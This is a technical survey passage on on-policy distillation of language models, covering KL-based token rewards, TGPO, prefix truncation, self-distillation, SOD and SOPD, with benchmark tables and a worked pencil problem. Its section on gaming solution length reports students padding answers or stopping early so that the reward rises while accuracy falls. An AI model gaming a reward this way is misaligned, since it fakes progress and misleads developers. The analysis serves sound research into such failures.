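Two methods established the approach. MiniLLM (Gu and colleagues, 2023) minimises a divergence over whole solutions, which accounts for how each token changes what the student writes afterwards. Generalized Knowledge Distillation, or GKD (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), compares next-token probabilities at each prefix. It lets developers choose the divergence and the share of training solutions that the student writes. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab described a simpler version that scores only the token the student wrote, and many later experiments start from it.

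### The loss as a reward for each token

The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, average over the student's own solutions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

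Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The inner sum weights each log ratio by the student's probability. Forward KL swaps the two models, so it weights each log ratio by the teacher's probability.

A vocabulary can have 150,000 tokens, so the full sum is expensive. But the token $y_t$ in the student's solution is already a random draw from $\pi_\theta$, and its log ratio alone is an unbiased estimate of the sum. With the sign reversed, it becomes a reward:

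$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This quantity replaces the advantage in the policy-gradient update. Suppose the student wrote "55" in the pencil solution with probability 0.6, and the teacher assigned that token probability 0.01. The token's advantage is −4.1. If the student wrote "75" in the previous step with probability 0.95 and the teacher assigned it 0.99, that token's advantage is +0.04. GRPO with an outcome reward would have penalised both tokens equally.

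The sampled form has the drawback that it makes "55" less likely without specifying "45" as the replacement. As Song and Zheng explain, the update raises the raw scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. This works well if the student gives "45" a probability of 0.3, but if the probability is 0.0001, the update barely raises its score.

The rewards are also very uneven. If the student assigns a token probability 0.5 and the teacher assigns it 0.4, the penalty is the log ratio of student to teacher probability, 0.22. If the teacher assigns it 0.001, the penalty is 6.2, about 28 times as large. The largest possible reward for that token is only 0.69, when the teacher assigns it probability 1.

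*Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in models that read both text and images. The gradient spiked around the 15th update, which the paper attributes to a few tokens to which the teacher assigned very low probability. The proposed remedy subtracts the batch's average reward from each token's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so that extreme values shrink the whole update. This removed the spikes, but average scores on seven benchmarks rose by only 0.4 to 0.8 points across three model sizes. Despite the spike, plain distillation still beat reinforcement learning on answers, so this kind of instability does not necessarily ruin a training run.

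### Teachers that differ too much from the student

Large mismatches become common when teacher and student write in different ways. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained one student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with each of two teachers. Training was stable with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model of the same kind. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the student's average solution grew from about 1,200 tokens to the 8,192-token limit within 55 updates, and the student's accuracy collapsed.

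Liu and colleagues call the second teacher "cross-family", although it is a later generation of Qwen. It is also much larger, and it writes long deliberations, averaging 3,946 tokens per solution against the student's 1,115. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The second teacher's most likely token matched the student's 84% of the time, modestly below the closer teacher's 89%, but the log ratios were almost twice as spread out.

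The collapse also happened when reverse KL was computed over the student's 100 most likely tokens, so noise from scoring one token at a time does not seem to be the main cause. Forward KL remained stable, which fits the explanation that reverse KL gives too little direction when the student assigns low probability to what the teacher would write.

Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization (TGPO) addresses this by taking the teacher's most likely next token at each of the student's prefixes and training the student to make that token more likely. For example, after "120 − 75 =", it directly raises the probability of "45". TGPO adds this training term to GRPO, which rewards correct answers, and reduces the term's weight to zero by update 200 of 300. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Every method with a teacher uses Qwen3-30B-A3B.

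| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Imitating teacher-written solutions | 39.5 | – |
| Reverse-KL distillation | 25.7 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with reverse KL added | 41.7 | 4.7 |
| GRPO alone | 43.4 | 32.2 |
| TGPO | 45.6 | 33.5 |

TGPO prevents the collapse, but most of its score comes from the outcome reward. The teacher adds 2.2 points for the larger student and 1.3 for the smaller. The table also shows that imitation can work better when the teacher is this different from the student. Training on the teacher's written solutions beat reverse-KL distillation by almost 14 points, so a student gains little from training on its own attempts if it can't use the teacher's corrections.

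A stronger teacher can also produce a weaker student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers that had already been trained with GRPO. The 4-billion-weight teacher averaged 65.4 on seven benchmarks, against 50.2 for the 1.7-billion-weight teacher, but its student averaged 26.7, against 28.1 for the smaller teacher's student. To explain this, the team compared the average token reward in the student's correct and wrong solutions. With the larger teacher, the average was consistently higher in the wrong ones.

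This check is easy to run before committing to a teacher, but an early reading can mislead, because the smaller teacher also favoured wrong solutions at first and then recovered. It is also unclear how badly the larger teacher's student failed. The paper's text gives it a score near 2% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the results list 13.5% for what appears to be the same setup.

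### Late tokens and the student's earlier mistakes

DAgger's guarantee depends on an expert that can recover from the learner's errors. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher can do this in *Less is More* by having it finish solutions that a student had begun. The teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 65.3% of a 500-problem MATH test set on its own. When it continued from the first 100 tokens of a solution by the student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it solved 62.7%. When it continued from the first 300 tokens, it solved 51.8%, barely more than the 51.0% the student solved alone.

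Zhou and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar text makes the teacher revert to plain text completion, which it learned in its earliest training. The test does not establish this, because any model that continues from a wrong step without rechecking it will do badly. Whatever the cause, the late rewards guide the student poorly. In the pencil solution, the teacher gives "11" a probability of 0.85 once the student has written "55", so the student can earn a reward for carrying its error forward.

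Their remedy is to stop each of the student's solutions after 100 tokens and train only on those tokens. The table shows accuracy on the same test set, and the result for full-length distillation comes from its best checkpoint.

| Student | Teacher | Before | Full solutions | First 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.95 | 62.35 | 65.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 69.20 | 65.85 | 69.20 |
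| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 73.80 | 5.40 | 75.15 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Qwen3-4B | 13.45 | 16.40 | 19.90 |

The last pair does cross model families, with a Gemma student from Google and a Qwen teacher from Alibaba. Training was stable only when solutions were cut off at 50 tokens, and the result shown uses that cutoff. With full solutions, the student's score fell 11.5 points between its best checkpoint and its last.

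Surprisingly, training on the first 100 tokens is enough. Zhou and colleagues point out that the opening of a solution usually sets up the problem and picks a method, and the rest carries out that method. After the student trained on the openings, its divergence from the teacher also fell by 30% to 40% on later tokens, which had received no training signal.

They also trained on the 100 tokens with the largest reverse KL, wherever those fell in the solution. These tokens made up about 93% of the total loss, but training on them raised accuracy only from 50.95% to 53.35%, so the tokens that contribute most to the loss can be among the least useful to learn from.

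Early stopping is not always better. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When the team trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, full solutions did slightly better than prefixes, at 58.2% against 56.2%. All the students could already reason to some extent, and Zhou and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which prefixes did not beat full solutions for a student that could not. A fixed cutoff also discards sound late steps, so other methods weight each step separately or have the teacher write some of the steps.

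### Loss of diversity

Suppose that after step 1 of the pencil problem, the teacher gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two valid continuations: multiplying 25 by 3, or dividing 120 by 5 to get each classroom's share. A student that always multiplies has a reverse KL of only 0.69, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives zero probability to the division, which the teacher would write half the time.

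A student that matched the teacher exactly would minimise both losses, so reverse KL does not require the student to narrow its choices. But a small student can't match a large teacher everywhere, and reverse KL gives only a small penalty for dropping alternatives. Once the student rarely divides at this point, it rarely samples the token whose reward would make division more likely again.

Jin and colleagues measured this with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. They counted tokens where the model's next-token distribution had an entropy of at least 1.0, slightly less than that of a choice among three equally likely tokens. On AIME problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens met this threshold, compared with 6.8% of the student's after distillation.

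Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation keeps the reverse-KL reward at every token and adds forward KL at the 15% to 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. The next table averages results over six benchmarks for the largest student, Qwen3-4B-Base. The last column gives the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved in eight attempts |
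|---|---|---|
| Imitating teacher-written solutions | 36.6 | 58.0 |
| GRPO | 41.8 | 56.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Entropy-aware version | 43.3 | 61.8 |

On-policy distillation improved a typical attempt more than imitation did, but the student solved slightly fewer problems in eight attempts, as we would expect if the attempts had become more alike. The entropy-aware version improved both measures. Its 5.1-point gain in the last column depends on three competition sets of 30 or 40 problems each, where one more solved problem adds 2.5 to 3.3 points. On the three larger benchmarks, the gain averages 3.2 points. For the two smaller students, the eight-attempt scores rose by 1.4 and 2.4 points.

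Diversity matters most to developers who plan to sample many solutions and select among them. Wang and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Their distilled students clearly led the untrained model up to about 64 attempts, after which the gap narrowed. They conclude that distillation mostly raises the probability of solutions the student could already reach. But some correct answers will be lucky guesses with so many attempts, so the narrowing gap is weak evidence about what the student can do.

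### Gaming the length of a solution

The teacher's rewards don't check whether the answer is correct, and the loss averages them over the length of the solution. Suppose a wrong solution has 500 tokens with an average reward of −0.3. If the student adds 1,500 filler tokens with rewards near zero, the average rises to about −0.075, although the solution is no better. The student can also gain by stopping early. The teacher assigns high probability to an opening such as "We are given the problem", and stopping there avoids the harder steps that might receive negative rewards.

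Wang and colleagues saw both. When their 4-billion-parameter teacher trained the already post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, solutions grew until they hit the length limit. When the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the student wrote only very short, safe responses late in the run. In both cases the average reward rose while accuracy fell. PURE's models had similarly exploited step counts when trained with a process reward model, so replacing the reward model with a teacher does not remove over-optimization.

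The team tried two ways to limit extreme rewards. One cuts off every reward outside a fixed range. The other replaces a reward $a$ with

$$\operatorname{sign}(a)\,\log(1+|a|)$$

which turns −6.2 into −2.0 and leaves −0.22 almost unchanged at −0.20. The extreme token then counts as much as ten ordinary ones instead of 28.

Whether the cutoff or the logarithm worked better depended on the teacher. With the smaller teacher, the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on seven benchmarks rose from 28.1 to 28.6 with the cutoff and to 30.4 with the logarithm. With the larger teacher, it rose from 26.7 to 28.1 with the cutoff and to 26.8 with the logarithm. The cutoff also needs tuning. Neither method ties the reward to a correct answer, so developers still need to track accuracy separately, as they do with step rewards.

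### A model as its own teacher

One way to get a teacher that writes like the student is to use the same model and show it a reference solution. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call this on-policy self-distillation. The student is given only the problem $x$ and writes a solution $y$. The teacher is also given the reference solution $s$ and computes next-token probabilities $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,s,y_{<t})$ along the student's solution, without writing one of its own. The update holds the teacher's probabilities fixed and changes the student's.

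Self-distillation requires known solutions but no stronger model, and it can make better use of those solutions than imitation does. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 17,000 problems with solutions. Imitating the solutions lowered the model's average on three competition benchmarks from 61.8 to 59.8. Self-distillation raised the average to 64.8, and GRPO raised it to 64.0.

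Some mismatch remains even when the teacher and student share weights. Zhao and colleagues found that differences in style between the two prompts produced much larger divergences than differences in mathematics, so they capped how much any one vocabulary entry can contribute to the loss.

The choice of reference solution also affects what the student learns. One correct solution to the pencil problem subtracts 75 from 120 and divides the remaining 45 by 5 to get 9. Another divides 120 by 5 to give each classroom 24 pencils, then subtracts the 15 that its pupils received, which also leaves 9. After "120 pencils in all", a teacher shown the first solution favours "25 × 3", and one shown the second favours "120 ÷ 5". Both are correct, but they train the student towards different next steps, and nothing in the student's prompt indicates which to follow.

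Saadi and Wang measured this by giving a teacher two valid references in turn while keeping the problem and the student's solution fixed. In one example, the teacher's five most likely next tokens under the two references had only one in common. To reduce this effect, they make four copies of the reference, hide a different random selection of about 30% of the tokens in each, and average the teacher's four distributions, which gives less weight to predictions that depend on one particular phrase of the reference.

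This made the teacher's targets less sensitive to the choice of reference on 80.4% of 500 problems. Across four models, average competition scores were 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than with ordinary self-distillation. All four copies come from one solution, so the target still favours that solution's method.

### Losing useful doubt

A teacher that has been given the reference solution assigns a low probability to "Wait, let me check" after a correct subtraction, because the reference already confirms the result. The student doesn't have the reference, so if it learns to skip the check whenever the teacher would, it will also skip the check after a wrong result such as 55.

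Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted uses of ten words that signal uncertainty, including "wait", "perhaps" and "check". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used them 182.5 times per response on a set of hard problems. When its prompt included a full solution, it used them 8.8 times per response, and its responses shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

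The team then trained the model on 800 correct responses of each type. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% with the responses written without help, and to 20.2% with those written with the solution in view. Correctness alone therefore did not make the responses good training examples. On-policy self-distillation with full solutions also lowered AIME accuracy, by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Cutting the deliberation from the reference and leaving only the final write-up made the drop smaller, but accuracy was still lower than before training.

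To test whether losing these words contributed to the drop in accuracy, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty for using those ten words, even in correct solutions. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but words such as "check" and "might" have other uses, so the penalty may have lowered accuracy in other ways too.

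Saadi and Wang got improvements from self-distillation, so it does not always have this effect. They used a different version of it than Kim and colleagues did, and differences in the loss or in the length of the training solutions may explain the conflicting results.

The range of problems also matters. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 128 problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems it fell behind GRPO, and on AIME problems it stayed below the untrained model even with the full training set of 14,000. Updating the teacher along with the student worsened the results, because the teacher became more confident as the student did. Keeping the teacher at its original weights reduced the damage.

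## Distilling by the step with SOD and SOPD

Two methods from 2026 use the step as the unit of distillation and keep the whole solution, whereas Zhou and colleagues cut it off after 100 tokens. SOD (May) keeps the reward for each token but gives each step its own weight. SOPD (August) has the teacher write its own version of each step, starting from what the student had written up to that point.

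### Why a failed tool call drives the models apart

In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train small models to reason with a Python interpreter. A step is whatever the model writes between two tool outputs. In text-only reasoning, the student adds one token at a time to the prefix, so its predictions and the teacher's usually diverge gradually. A tool call adds a whole block of text that neither model wrote. If the call fails, the block may be a long error message, and small students often respond by repeating the call. The teacher rarely fails several times in a row, so a prefix with three error messages is unfamiliar to it and its predictions become less certain.

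Zhong and colleagues measured this on 800 rollouts. Divergence between student and teacher rose slowly in text-only reasoning and sharply as tool errors accumulated, and the entropy of the teacher's predictions rose as well. They also argue that the jump grows at least in proportion to the length of the tool output, but their proof has a gap. Its key inequality gives an upper bound on the shift, while the claim needs a lower bound, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

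Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCOD*, found the same growth from turn to turn in ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. Plain distillation from a much larger teacher left Qwen3-1.7B with a success rate of 0.3%. One version of their remedy limits the student to the first few turns of each task at first, then lengthens the episodes as training proceeds. This raised the success rate to about 24%.

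### How SOD weights a step

SOD leaves the length of the episode alone and looks at the token rewards $A_t$, each of which is the teacher's log probability minus the student's. The divergence of step $k$ is their average size, ignoring sign, over the $n_k$ tokens that the student wrote in that step:

$$d_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{step }k}|A_t|$$

The first step has weight 1. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weight of each later step is

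$$w_k=\min\left(\prod_{u=1}^{k-1}\frac{d_u}{d_{u+1}},\;1.2\right)$$

The product reduces to $d_1/d_k$ because every divergence between the first and the current one appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. These intermediate divergences therefore have no effect, even though the product looks like a running record of the student's drift.

| Step | Divergence | Weight | Weight × divergence |
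|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last column is constant because, unless the cap of 1.2 applies, the weight scales each step so that its token rewards have the same average size as those of step 1. A step that has gone badly still counts, but it can't dominate the others.

The weight also depends heavily on the divergence of the rollout's first step. When that divergence is high, SOD reduces the weights of later steps less. In one of the paper's examples, a step with a divergence of 0.476 gets a weight of 0.46 because the first step's divergence was only 0.218. In another, the first step has a divergence of 0.497, and every later step gets the maximum weight.

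### SOD's results

The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Zhong and colleagues had trained further with GRPO. SOD adds its weighted distillation loss to GRPO's outcome reward, and the plain distillation baseline adds its own loss to the same reward. The table shows averages over two AIME competitions, a science test and a coding test.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
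| None | 12.16 | 17.10 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 8.97 | 25.91 |
| GRPO | 11.32 | 25.39 |
| Plain on-policy distillation with GRPO | 20.04 | 36.27 |
| SOD | 24.22 | 42.98 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 20.86%, which is a relative gain, since 24.22 is 4.18 points above 20.04. The result is still fairly solid because the scores average five runs and SOD's lead on each benchmark exceeds the reported spread. When the team replaced the 4B teacher with a 14B one, the 0.6B student got worse under plain distillation but better under SOD. All of these models are from the Qwen3 family, and Python was the only tool.

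Zhong and colleagues then changed the weighting for the 1.7B student and kept the rest of the method.

| Weighting | Average |
|---|---|
| SOD | 42.98 |
| No cap on the weight | 38.10 |
| Weight falls 10% per step after the first failed call | 37.14 |
| Equal weights | 34.70 |
| No distillation after the first failed call | 31.85 |

Dropping the teacher's signal after the first failed call did worst of all, so the signal after that point is useful on balance. The cap is a small part of the formula, but removing it lowers performance by 4.9 points, most of SOD's 6.7-point lead over plain distillation. Without a cap, a step on which the models almost agree can get a very large weight. If the first step's divergence is 0.5 and a later one's is 0.02, the later step counts 25 times as much as the first.

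The score for equal weights is puzzling. With every weight set to 1, SOD is the same method as plain distillation with GRPO, yet its score differs from the 36.27 reported for that method in the main results. Nothing in the paper explains the difference, so the benefit of weighting is either 6.7 or 8.3 points, depending on which score is the baseline.

A fixed decay may suit other setups better. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) gives step $t$ a weight of $\kappa^t$ and takes its prefixes from recorded runs of the teacher. The student writes only the current step, so its earlier errors never enter the prefix. The weight falls at later steps because the teacher's recorded path becomes less like one the student would have taken.

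### Having the teacher write the step

SOD changes how strongly the student learns from each token, but the teacher's feedback still covers one token at a time. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) argues that this would be a problem even with a perfect teacher. Suppose the student has just written "55 left" in the pencil problem, and the teacher would continue with "Wait, 120 − 75 is 45." The teacher gives a high probability to "Wait" at the next position. But the student wrote something else there, and the teacher's next prediction is conditioned on that word, so the teacher may keep favouring "Wait". The student can then learn to begin a correction without being shown how to finish it.

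In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) first have the student finish a whole solution, or a whole episode in an agent task. A program then divides the text into steps, at blank lines and headings in mathematics and at turns in agent tasks. For each step, the teacher receives the problem and the student's earlier steps, and writes the next step itself. Training then makes the student more likely to write the teacher's step when given the same problem and earlier steps.

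The teacher's steps never enter the prefix for another step, and the environment never executes them. Each teacher step therefore starts from the student's original path, and the teacher can write all its steps in parallel.

If $h_k$ is the student's prefix and $\tilde{s}_k$ is the teacher's step, the loss for a solution of $K$ steps is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|\tilde{s}_k|}\sum_{j}-\log\pi_\theta(\tilde{s}_{k,j}\mid h_k,\tilde{s}_{k,<j})$$

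The inner average stops a long step from counting more than a short one. In practice the outer average runs over all the steps in a batch, so a solution with more steps still has more influence.

SOPD lies between two familiar methods. If the whole solution is one step, the only prefix is the problem itself, and the student simply imitates a complete solution by the teacher. That is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If each step is one token $v$, drawn at random from the teacher's distribution, the expected loss at prefix $h$ is

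$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_T}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(v\mid h)\right]=H(\pi_T)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The teacher's entropy $H(\pi_T)$ doesn't depend on the student, so this is on-policy distillation with forward KL. The second limit requires the teacher to sample its tokens at random. In the mathematics experiments, the teacher instead always wrote its most likely token. With one-token steps, this would give the extra training term in Liu and colleagues' TGPO.

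SOPD needs only text from the teacher, so it works even when the teacher's probabilities are hidden behind a commercial interface. However, using only text loses information about alternatives. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) points out that a full distribution can favour one operation while leaving some probability on another, which a single continuation doesn't show. If the teacher gives slightly more probability to 25 × 3 than to 120 ÷ 5 after the first pencil step, a student that learns from the teacher's most likely text is trained only on the multiplication.

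### SOPD's results and its borrowed baselines

The ALFWorld experiment distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher, trained on ALFWorld tasks, into a 3-billion-parameter student. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The hard tasks are those the teacher failed in all ten attempts.

| Method | Seen rooms (140 tasks) | Unseen rooms (134) | Hard (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 85.71 | 76.87 | 6.61 |
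| Imitating the teacher's successful runs | 32.14 | 25.37 | 4.96 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 65.72 | 60.45 | 10.74 |
| TCOD, lengthening episodes | 81.43 | 79.19 | 9.92 |
| SOPD | 84.29 | 82.09 | 10.74 |

Sun and colleagues produced only the last row and copied the others from Wang and colleagues' TCOD paper. The models and evaluation settings match, but any difference in the training code or the amount of training would look like a difference between methods. Sun and colleagues also report only one SOPD run, without error bars. SOPD's gain over plain distillation is unlikely to be luck, at 26 tasks in the seen rooms and 29 in the unseen ones. Its lead over TCOD is only about four tasks in each, which could easily be luck.

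SOPD and plain distillation each complete 13 of the hard tasks. This is unsurprising if SOPD's advantage comes from showing the student the teacher's complete actions, since the teacher rarely finds the right actions on these tasks.

The mathematics experiment used Qwen3-4B with its long "thinking" mode off. The teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning. Here the team ran plain distillation itself, also for ten updates on the same problems.

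| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT Feb. 2025 | HMMT Nov. 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 21.5 | 21.9 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 15.4 |
| Teacher | 58.0 | 54.6 | 32.5 | 38.9 | 46.0 |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 61.9 | 57.0 | 32.5 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| SOPD | 71.8 | 67.4 | 38.9 | 52.7 | 57.7 |

The table doesn't compare the student fairly with its teacher, which scored almost 12 points lower. The first two rows come from *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), which cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, while Sun and colleagues allowed 32,768. SOPD's student wrote more and more steps as training went on, so it may well have used the extra length. Testing the teacher at the longer limit would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

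SOPD's ten-point lead over plain distillation is more informative, because both had the same longer limit. But besides differing in step length, plain distillation used reverse KL on sampled tokens and a learning rate five times as high. Each method was again run only once, and we can't tell how much of the gain came from having the teacher write whole steps.

### A student that errs at step two

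The average scores don't show what the two methods do with a solution that goes wrong early and stays wrong. Suppose the student solves the pencil problem like this, and treat each line as a step:

1. 5 × 24 = 120 pencils in all
2. 25 × 3 = 85 pencils for the pupils
3. 120 − 85 = 35 pencils left
4. 35 ÷ 5 = 7 pencils per classroom

At step 2 the prefix is still correct, so the teacher's signal should be most reliable here. SOPD uses it fully, and the student trains on "25 × 3 = 75 pencils for the pupils". SOD weakens it. If the step has ten tokens, and "85" has a reward of −4 while the others are near zero, the step's divergence is 0.4. With a divergence of 0.1 at step 1, the weight is 0.25, and the penalty on "85" shrinks from 4 to 1. The divergence is high because the student has just made a mistake, but SOD treats it as a sign that the teacher's signal has become unreliable.

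What happens at steps 3 and 4 depends on whether the teacher notices the 85.

| Method | The teacher carries on from 85 | The teacher goes back to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| SOD | Rewards near zero for "35" and "7", at about full weight | Penalties on the student's tokens, at reduced weight, without the repair written out |
| SOPD | Training to write "120 − 85 = 35" and then "35 ÷ 5 = 7" | Training to write a repair from each prefix |

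If the teacher carries on, the models agree again, the divergence falls back to 0.1 and SOD's weight returns to 1. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern of weights recovery, but the student has not corrected its error. SOPD teaches the student to continue from the false number. The harm is limited because the subtraction itself is correct, but the student is practising continuing without checking. Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which a teacher finished a student's solutions, suggests that this is common.

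If the teacher goes back to fix the error, SOPD has a clear advantage. Its target for step 3 could be a complete repair, such as "Wait, 25 × 3 is 75, so 45 pencils are left". But the prefix for step 4 contains the student's 85 and 35, not the repair, so the teacher has to fix the error again. The student may therefore be trained twice on fixing the error but never on continuing from the fix. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* avoids this by having the teacher refine the whole trajectory, so that later steps follow from corrected ones, although the text is then no longer the student's own.

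SOD has one safeguard that SOPD lacks, since SOPD uses no outcome reward. SOD's GRPO term depends on whether the final answer is correct, and 7 is wrong. If other attempts at the problem succeed, that term penalises steps 3 and 4 even where student and teacher agreed on them.

One example in *SOD* shows the opposite pattern, in which divergence keeps rising. The student had to find the value at −1 of the polynomial whose roots are $ab-c^2$, $ac-b^2$ and $bc-a^2$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the roots of $x^3+8x^2-x+3$. It called a numerical library that the sandbox could not load, got errors three times, and guessed 15. Divergence rose from 0.218 to 1.284 and the weight fell to 0.17.

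The paper describes such states as irrecoverable, but this problem can be solved without a computer. Each new root is eight times an old root minus one, which leads to the right answer, 1536, in a few lines. A teacher that abandoned the code at step 4 and solved the problem by hand would provide the most useful supervision in the rollout, and SOD would give it a weight of 0.31. The teacher's entropy was high by then, so it may not have done this, and we can't determine whether it did from divergence alone.

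### Agreement is not correctness

Low divergence shows that two models make similar predictions, but both can be wrong. Song and Zheng likewise caution that a response or repair can be compatible with the teacher without being logically valid. Models from the same family, which both SOD and SOPD use, may be especially likely to share mistakes.

Disagreement between the student and teacher also doesn't show that the teacher is right. In *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation*, Saadi and Wang (2026) used a PRM to score the next token each model proposed after the same prefix. The 1.5-billion-weight student scored at least as well as its 7-billion-weight teacher at 28.8% of the points compared. This figure is only a rough guide because it includes ties and the PRM was built to judge steps rather than single tokens.

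Saadi and Wang weight distillation by the student's score divided by the teacher's. On mathematics this averaged 59.96, about two points better than the next-best method. But it would not fix the pencil solution. At step 2, the student's "85" scores 0.05 and the teacher's "75" scores 0.97, which gives a weight of 0.05, so this method also gives little weight to correcting a new mistake. Saadi and Wang intend this, because they think a student gains little from targets far beyond its ability. At step 3 both models would probably propose 35, and the ratio would then be 1 however low the PRM scored them.

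*STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the error directly. An annotator model reads each solution and marks key passages in correct ones or errors in wrong ones, up to a quarter of the text. Distillation applies only to the marked text, with the model acting as its own teacher. It stops after 40 updates, and GRPO finishes the training. For the pencil solution, a good annotator would mark step 2 and leave steps 3 and 4 to the outcome reward. On Qwen3-8B, marking key passages in correct solutions beat GRPO by 2.8 points with a strong annotator and by 1.9 when the model annotated its own work. Marking errors worked better on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

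*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) instead trains the teacher before distillation begins. It cuts student solutions off at random points, has the teacher finish them, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the teacher when it succeeds. If the partial solution contains 85, the teacher can earn the reward only by going back to correct it. Both SOD and SOPD could use a teacher trained this way.

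### How long a step should be

SOD is less sensitive to errors in long steps because it averages divergence over the tokens in a step. A reward of −4 on one token adds 0.4 to the divergence of a ten-token step, but only 0.02 to that of a 200-token step. SOD's rollouts have about three to seven tool calls, and all the reasoning between two consecutive calls counts as one step. With steps this long, SOD can still detect a run of failed calls, but a single arithmetic error may barely change the weight.

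For SOPD, short steps are the greater risk, because a step must be long enough to contain a repair. In the mathematics experiment, the teacher's steps averaged 29 tokens at the first update and 45 at the last, and each ended at a paragraph break or heading. If the teacher's paragraph contains only "Wait, let me check that", the target ends before the check begins, and the student again learns fragments.

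*Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a case with the shortest possible step, a single token. Token-level distillation corrected the token where the student left the teacher's path, but the student's continuation still didn't rejoin it. Longer steps can include the continuation. However, they also make the training text less like the student's own writing, because more of each target follows the teacher's own words. In the limit, SOPD becomes the imitation that on-policy distillation was meant to improve on.

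Sun and colleagues chose natural boundaries and did not compare the resulting steps with shorter or longer ones. A useful test would vary only how much the teacher writes from each prefix, keeping the loss, the teacher's decoding and the learning rate fixed.

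## Beam search guided by step scores

SOD and SOPD are training methods. Guided decoding usually applies step scores through beam search, in which the program keeps $w$ prefixes at a time, a number called the beam width, and samples $b$ continuations of each:

1. Sample $b$ versions of the next step for every kept prefix. In the first round the only prefix is the problem itself, so all $w\times b$ candidates start from there.
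2. Score every candidate with the PRM.
3. Keep the $w$ candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the kept solutions are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

Suppose $w=2$ and $b=2$, and the search has kept two partial solutions to the pencil problem after step 2. One has 75 pencils going to the pupils, and the other divides 120 by 5 to give each classroom 24. The scores in this example are invented.

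| Kept prefix | Candidate for step 3 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 in all, 75 for the pupils | 45 left | 0.96 | Keep |
| 120 in all, 75 for the pupils | 55 left | 0.05 | Discard |
| 120 in all, 24 per classroom | 5 pupils in each take 15 | 0.91 | Keep |
| 120 in all, 24 per classroom | 24 − 3 = 21 left in each | 0.08 | Discard |

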